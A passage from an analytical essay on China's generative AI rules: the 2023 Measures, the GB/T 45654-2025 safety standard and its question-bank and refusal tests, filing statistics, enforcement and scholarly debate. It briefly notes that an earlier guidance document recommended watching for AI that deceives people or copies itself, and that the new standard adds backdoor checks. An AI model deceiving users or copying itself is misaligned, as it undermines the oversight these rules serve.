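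The authorities then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies have no general legal duty to follow, but its introduction says it supports filing, so an applicant can hardly ignore it. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as the police research institute where 盛 and colleagues work. Zhang Linghan, one of the legal scholars at the 2024 symposium on an AI statute, is also a named drafter.

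The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern the socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing and seven concern the rights of others. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. The first 29 define the "illegal and unhealthy information" that providers must keep out of training data.

The provider first samples each data source, such as a website, supplier or open dataset, before and after collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It then filters everything it keeps. Assessors read at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images and so on), of which 96 percent must be clean. They also run keyword lists or classifiers over at least 10 percent of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

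To test outputs, the provider builds three question banks and updates them at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 for human checking and at least 1,000 for automated checking, and 90 percent of the model's answers in each check must be clean. The answers must be the model's raw output, before any filtering, which probably explains why officials want an account without the additional moderation.

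The other two banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent. A provider therefore cannot pass by blocking every political topic. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in its translation of the 2024 document that such guidance is specific to China's tightly censored internet.

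For a chatbot that produces only Chinese text, the main question bank needs 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14, or 850 + 280 = 1,130. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. If human reviewers find 92 unsafe answers in 1,000 and a classifier finds 104 in its own 1,000, the scores are 90.8 and 89.6 percent, and the chatbot fails because both must reach 90. In the refusal tests, it must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. At least 3,840 of 4,000 training texts must be clean.

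A model can pass the standard's test with 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, but Article 4(1) of the Measures bans subversive or separatist output and allows no such margin. The standard measures only whether a service is safe enough to file, so a provider with a filing number can still break the law if its service produces banned output.

Most of the figures are unchanged from the 2024 document, but their status has changed. The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in the main text of GB/T 45654-2025, while the sampling thresholds for training data, the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The 2025 standard also omits several earlier provisions. TC260-003 required anyone building on a third party's base model to use a filed one, and required providers to assess the supply chain for their chips. It also recommended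 that they watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The new standard adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

### Three cases

A company that runs a model only for its own staff is exempt because the use is non-public, so it needs neither an assessment nor a filing. This changes once outsiders can use the tool. 解 and 赵 advised that a test version may count as public if it has enough users, and that a customer-service bot supplied to a business may also count if the business lets the general public use it.

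A company that offers a public chatbot running on its own model needs a security assessment, an algorithm filing and a service filing. Under the 2025 standard, it must also repeat the assessment after any major update.

A public app that calls somebody else's filed model needs registration if it meets the Article 17 test. The CAC requires an app already on the market to state which filed or registered service it uses, with the model's name and number. The notice for Alibaba's Qianwen app, *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, for example, describes the algorithm and names two filed models, one filed by Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the other by a Shanghai company. The app has its own online number, dated 12 May 2025, in the name of a third company.

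The CAC offers registration to apps that "directly" call a filed model. An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot register this way. A company that retrains a filed model may not qualify either, though the announcement does not address that case.

### How many services have filed

Eleven companies had reportedly completed algorithm filings and "received approval" by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the Measures took effect. Sun and Zeng inferred that the companies had also passed security assessments, but could not tell whether all of them had been required to file.

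*China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, records a total of 611 filed services and 306 registered applications by 1 November 2025. The CAC put the totals at 1,245 and 955 on 31 October 2026, so filings had roughly doubled in a year and registrations had tripled. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration, compared with 133 new service filings, so growth is shifting towards products built on existing models. The new filings included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion.

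Filings are also concentrated in Beijing, which had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). All these counts include only successful filings. The CAC's announcement doesn't give the number of services that failed or withdrew, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from it.

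### Inspection and enforcement

Article 19 lets the authorities inspect any provider, including one outside Article 17. The provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work, and must give "necessary" technical and data support. The wording does not require providers to hand over the actual data and algorithms, although an inspector could argue that "necessary" support includes access to a dataset. Sun and Zeng, however, read the article as requiring providers to hand over both, and so think it is stricter than the draft, which asked only for descriptions.

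On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. In the explanation quoted by 解 and 赵, the operator cited the deep synthesis rules and missing permits, including one from the industry ministry.

More recent enforcement has focused on labels. Bird & Bird reports that in November 2025 the CAC summoned the operators of a batch of apps that had failed to label AI-generated content properly, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores. Shanghai's CAC office ran a separate campaign among generative AI companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says that enforcement intensified during 2026 and attributes this to the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. Labelling faults are visible in the finished product, so they are much easier to prove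 than a poorly run assessment.

It is harder to know whether providers keep to the standard after filing. In an introductory note to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given fierce competition and the rapid turnover of models. The CAC's figures give that doubt some support. Companies update their models constantly, but the CAC recorded only one change to a filed service's details in September and October 2026. However, many updates may be too small to alter the filed information.

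### Is filing a licence?

The Measures do not describe filing as a licence. Article 23 covers licences separately and requires providers to obtain one where a statute or administrative regulation demands it. The drafters had little choice but to keep the two separate, since the Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create licences through departmental rules.

Chinese scholars of administrative law had criticised disguised licensing before the Measures existed. Wang Youhai (2023), of the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* that filing exists to inform regulators and does not prohibit any activity. He lists "filing-type licensing" among the abuses that harm businesses. He classes filing as an administrative act, though not one of the established types. Liu Tianlong (2025) disagrees in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, classing algorithm filing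 as an "administrative factual act", roughly an official step that does not itself create or remove rights. If Liu is right, a company would find it harder to challenge a refusal in court.

His description fits the written rules for algorithm filing, which let a provider launch first and file within ten working days, but it does not fit the filing of a generative AI service. In service filing, officials at two levels test the model and can reject it, and a provider that operates without a filing number risks a suspension order under Article 21. For a company with its own model, service filing therefore works much like a licence, even though Article 17 no longer says that the assessment must come before launch. Registration is less demanding because the model behind the app has already passed service filing.

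The label has practical consequences for a company that fails. The Licensing Law entitles a rejected applicant to written reasons and sets deadlines for the decision, whereas the Measures provide neither for service filing. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article on algorithm filing for generative AI, proposes some of the missing safeguards. Authorities would have a clear duty to accept documents and review the procedure, tell applicants what to correct, and apply review standards that differ by type of algorithm.

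## Do scholars think the Measures balance control and development?

Article 3 gives development and security equal weight, but scholars disagree about which the Measures favour. This is partly because some wrote about ChatGPT or the April draft, and others about the final text before there was much enforcement to study. They also mean different things by control, and a text can be strict about political content but do little about discrimination or privacy.

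### Prevention or catching up?

Liu Yanhong, the professor of criminal law, described three dangers in a 2023 article on ChatGPT, which Abiri and Huang summarise. A model may produce biased or false information that gets past online monitoring. It may confirm its users' prejudices, which erodes trust and could lead to unrest. And because its training data contains errors, it may produce more false information than current technology can check at a reasonable cost. The third danger is the best argument for preventive supervision. If nobody can check the output after its release, removing it in response to a complaint comes too late, so controls have to start with the data and the model. Her argument is about the technology in general, so it doesn't show whether the checks in the Measures would catch these errors.

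Wang Liming, by contrast, holds that the greatest danger for China is falling behind technologically, according to Zou and Zhang. On this view, a weak AI industry makes China less secure, so a rule that holds Chinese companies back harms security as well as the economy. Zou and Zhang cite this point about national priorities when explaining why the final text leans further towards development than the draft. It gives regulators a reason to consider the harm each rule could do, but it does not show which rules do too much harm.

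The two positions can be combined, since a government could supervise public chatbots closely and leave research alone, which is roughly what Article 2 does. Abiri and Huang write that critics of strict rules are often linked with the industry, while supporters tend to be influential in legal academia and close to the government's view. Wang does not fit that division, since he helped draft the Civil Code.

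### A deliberate slowdown?

Abiri and Huang argued in 2023 that China's regulators meant to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. They were writing about the final Measures, which they accepted were milder than the draft.

Abiri and Huang start with the early years of China's data economy, which Chinese scholars call the "illegal rise", when companies tested the limits of the law and officials tolerated or even supported them. Officials later tightened control. Abiri and Huang think officials turn to preventive regulation when the political stakes are high, as they are with a technology that can mass-produce realistic content. They read the Measures as judging providers by outcomes, making technical suppliers responsible for prevention, and covering services from abroad. Such rules, they argue, will make companies extremely careful and therefore slower to release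 products. Abiri and Huang welcome this, because slower development in China would weaken the argument that other countries must race ahead.

The argument that the Measures could slow companies down is more convincing than the claim that anyone intended this. The outcome-based reading is doubtful for the clauses that require only "effective measures". The Measures' reach over foreign services may even help Chinese developers. Abiri and Huang themselves call it protectionist and compare it with the blocking of Google and YouTube, which left room for domestic alternatives. They also suggest that the security assessment might not apply to a tool used only for planning trips. That fits a narrower thesis, that regulators were cautious about politically sensitive services but not about generative AI as a whole.

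### Lenient now, late later?

Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the final text. She argues that the Measures and various local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to encourage the industry. She draws on the theory that law has "expressive" powers besides its sanctions, because it shows people what the government wants and helps them coordinate. China's crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had frightened investors, so a text that promised support for AI gave them useful information.

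She also explains why the state would be lenient. It makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American restrictions on chip exports have sharpened the rivalry between the two countries, and the Chinese economy weakened in 2023. Harms such as job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened political stability. In her view, leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but it may also delay regulation until after accidents or even disasters.

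She describes Article 17 as a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed, and she names fear of losing control over public discourse as the main reason China regulated AI so early. Her thesis is therefore most convincing for harms other than political ones. Even for those harms, "little protective value" is too strong, because the Guangzhou Internet Court used the duties on labelling and complaints to find a provider at fault.

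Later practice partly supports her warning about delay. The 2025 national standard, for example, dropped the recommendation to watch for deceptive or self-copying AI. But regulators also issued detailed labelling rules in 2025, so they have not simply left the industry alone.

### What later growth can and cannot show

Chinese generative AI kept advancing. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, cites an overview that counted 188 filed generative AI services in August 2024, less than a sixth of the CAC's total for October 2026. In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that competed with leading American systems. Abiri and Huang had written of China stepping back from "breakneck AI advancement" and giving the rest of the world a pause, which was wrong as a forecast.

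Their claim about the regulators' intentions could still be right, since a government may try to slow an industry and fail, or change its mind. Abiri and Huang cite China's zero-Covid policy as a precaution that ended quickly once the political principle behind it changed.

The industry's growth also does not show that the Measures helped, or that they did no harm. The Measures applied to public services across mainland China from the same day, so there is no comparable group of Chinese services outside the rules to show whether the industry would have grown faster or slower under different ones. Other changes at the same time could also have affected growth. Models improved worldwide, American chip controls affected what Chinese companies could buy, and the state promoted AI across the economy through its "AI-plus" initiative, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes in its account of the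 new five-year plan.

The filing total is a poor measure in any case. Filing is compulsory for many services, so a rising total partly reflects compliance. Article 2 exempts research, so a company's models can improve quickly while its public products wait for approval. Better evidence would include how long each filing took, how many applicants gave up and which features companies removed to pass, none of which the CAC's totals show.

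### Content security first, and no appeal

Zou and Zhang find that the Measures favour development but still put content security first. They cite the addition of the statute on scientific progress to Article 1, and note that official statements usually place "development" before "security". Word order is weak evidence, but they also make the better argument that the Measures treat technology separately from services. Much of the second chapter encourages research and new applications, while the third places duties on companies that serve the public.

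Those duties mostly repeat or refine older rules. Zou and Zhang cite a commentator who found only two things really new, the treatment of providers as content producers and the specific requirements for training data. They think the drafters may have been conservative on purpose, to keep China's AI rules consistent with one another. Keeping close to older rules would also have limited the burden on large internet companies, which already had staff and systems for moderating content.

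Users are in a weaker position. Zou and Zhang note that the Measures do not provide for an appeal if a provider wrongly restricts or cuts off a user under Article 14. Suppose a historian asks a chatbot about a sensitive event and the provider closes the account. The historian can complain to the provider under Article 15, and can report it to the authorities under Article 18 if it has broken the rules. Neither article entitles the historian to a review by someone other than the provider or to have the account restored. The historian may be able to sue under the service agreement, but the Measures set no standard for such a case.

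Providers' incentives make the gap worse, because a company that ignores an illegal prompt risks a penalty, while the Measures provide no specific penalty for suspending an innocent user. Zou and Zhang fear that decisions will be arbitrary and that standards will differ between services. They still want users to bear more responsibility than they do now, depending on how much they contributed to the output and what they intended to do with it. Adding those duties without a way to appeal would leave users worse off.

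### Are the categories out of date?

Qin Ruibiao of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics criticises the structure of the final text. In *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, Qin (2024) argues that the Measures rest on three ideas from an earlier generation of AI: risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency. Large models are general-purpose and can develop abilities that smaller ones lack. Companies also build applications on models they buy as a service.

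Each of the three ideas then has a problem. One model can write advertisements and answer medical questions, so a single risk grade won't fit it. Several companies may share control of a product, so a rule aimed at one platform misses part of the supply chain. Officials learn less from disclosures about how an algorithm works when its developers cannot fully explain its answers. Qin would keep the existing framework but regulate in layers, revise the rules faster and extend duties to more of the supply chain. Qin would also use ethical governance to compensate for what nobody can explain.

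Practice has since moved partway towards his position. The CAC's split between filing and registration is a simple form of layering. The national standard tests a model's answers, which officials can do without understanding how the model works. But Article 22 still treats model developers and application companies alike.

In their 2025 article *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences propose a broader approach called "smart regulation", in which the government mainly creates the conditions for companies and third parties to share the work of supervision. They think China's approach may be too rigid and complain that the Measures do not divide powers between departments. They expect agencies to all take on easy problems but hesitate over disputed ones. The police ministry's researchers later made the same complaint about unclear duties.

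The two authors would set up a dedicated body, modelled partly on the EU's AI Office. They also recommend flexible and even "slow" regulation, which would patch existing rules while the technology develops, because generative AI caused no large-scale disaster between late 2022 and June 2024. That period is too short to be strong evidence, and Angela Zhang would object that waiting for an accident makes regulation late. Their comparison with Europe is also unreliable, since they put ChatGPT in the EU AI Act's high-risk class, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

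Others want different rules for different actors. Zhang and Zhang, in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI* (2025), call the existing content rules piecemeal and poorly connected. For developers, they propose mainly soft law applied in advance, such as guidance without direct penalties. Those who use the technology would face binding rules and penalties afterwards. This would ease the burden on developers, but it does little to address Liu's worry that there may be too much false content to check after release.

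Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warn in *人工智能立法* against "over-securitisation", or treating too many issues as security matters. They want explicit safety limits and rules that vary with how the technology is used. Some recent private-law proposals would instead increase the risk that providers carry. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), for example, argues that a provider should be presumed at fault when it generates false personal information.

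### Remedies in two proposed AI laws

Scholars have also drafted two complete AI laws, neither of which has official status. One is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law. DigiChina has translated version 1.0, and the third version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues), followed in June 2025. The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), came from a group led by Zhang Linghan.

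| | Academy's model law | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | Permit for research or services on a "negative list", filing for the rest (version 1.0) | Registration within seven working days of notice that a service is "critical AI" |
| Person seriously affected by an AI product | Explanation and a right to complain (1.0, Art. 36) | Explanation, refusal of a decision made solely by AI, and a new decision with human involvement (Art. 35) |
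| Where to complain | To the regulator, about unlawful activity on the negative list (1.0, Art. 31) | To the provider, which must give reasons for a refusal, then to a court (Art. 40) |
| Liability | Safe harbour for generative AI (3.0) | Liability for breach of duty, presumed fault for critical AI, and a safe harbour based on notice (Arts. 85 and 87) |

Wang and colleagues describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as more flexible and friendlier to innovation. Most of them are also listed among the drafters of the model law's third version, so they are not favouring their own side. Their contrast holds for research, because Version 1.0 of the model law would require a permit even to develop AI on the negative list, whereas the scholars' draft exempts scientific research. But the scholars' draft would also require every developer and provider to assess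 security risks before offering a product. This would restore the broad scope of the April 2023 draft, although companies could do the assessment themselves.

The model law would give companies seeking approval more certainty than the current filing procedure does. Version 1.0 gives the authority 45 days, extendable by 10, to decide on a complete application and requires written reasons for a refusal. It would also create a national AI office, which addresses the complaint about divided powers more directly than the draft by Zhang and colleagues does. Their draft would leave supervision with the existing departments and add a mechanism to coordinate them.

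The scholars' draft is promising but unclear for the historian whose account was suspended. Article 35 would allow the historian to demand human review if software alone made the decision and the effect was significant, but not if an employee made it. Article 40 would let people sue when their request to exercise a right is refused, but the draft's list of user rights does not include keeping an account. The third version of the model law adds clauses on end-user rights and whistleblower protection, according to its published description. An express right to challenge a suspension would still be the best way to close the gap.

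The scholars' draft deals better with small harms that affect many people. Article 92 lets prosecutors, consumer organisations and other approved bodies sue when a provider's violation affects many individuals. This would help with the "large-scale micro-infringement" that worries Xu Wei of Shanghai. The draft also restores fines, with a maximum of 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover in serious cases. Companies that have an effective compliance system and cooperate could receive reduced penalties.

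### The national law and the 2026 measures

An official AI law is still some way off. Wang and colleagues report that the State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The National People's Congress's standing committee was vaguer in its 2024 plan, which mentions projects on the "healthy development" of AI. On 24 June 2025, Congress representatives proposed a national AI law that would classify risks and clarify duties across a system's life, according to HSF Kramer. The Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

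The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20, on AI, commits the state to supporting innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. It gives later rules a basis in statute but, as Legal 500 notes, sets no detailed duties for companies. The scholars who edited the 2024 symposium on an AI statute wrote that faster legislation had become the mainstream view, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still disputed.

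China continues to regulate by type of service. It already had rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, and in 2026 it adopted measures on human-like AI services, such as companions that imitate a person. The 2023 Measures deal with emotional dependence only briefly. Article 10 requires providers to guard minors against over-reliance or addiction, but the final text dropped the April draft's wider duty towards all users. Separate measures let regulators deal with a particular kind of product without reopening the 2023 text or waiting for a national law. They also add to what Zou and Zhang call a patchwork, because a public chatbot that plays a companion is also covered by the 2023 Measures.
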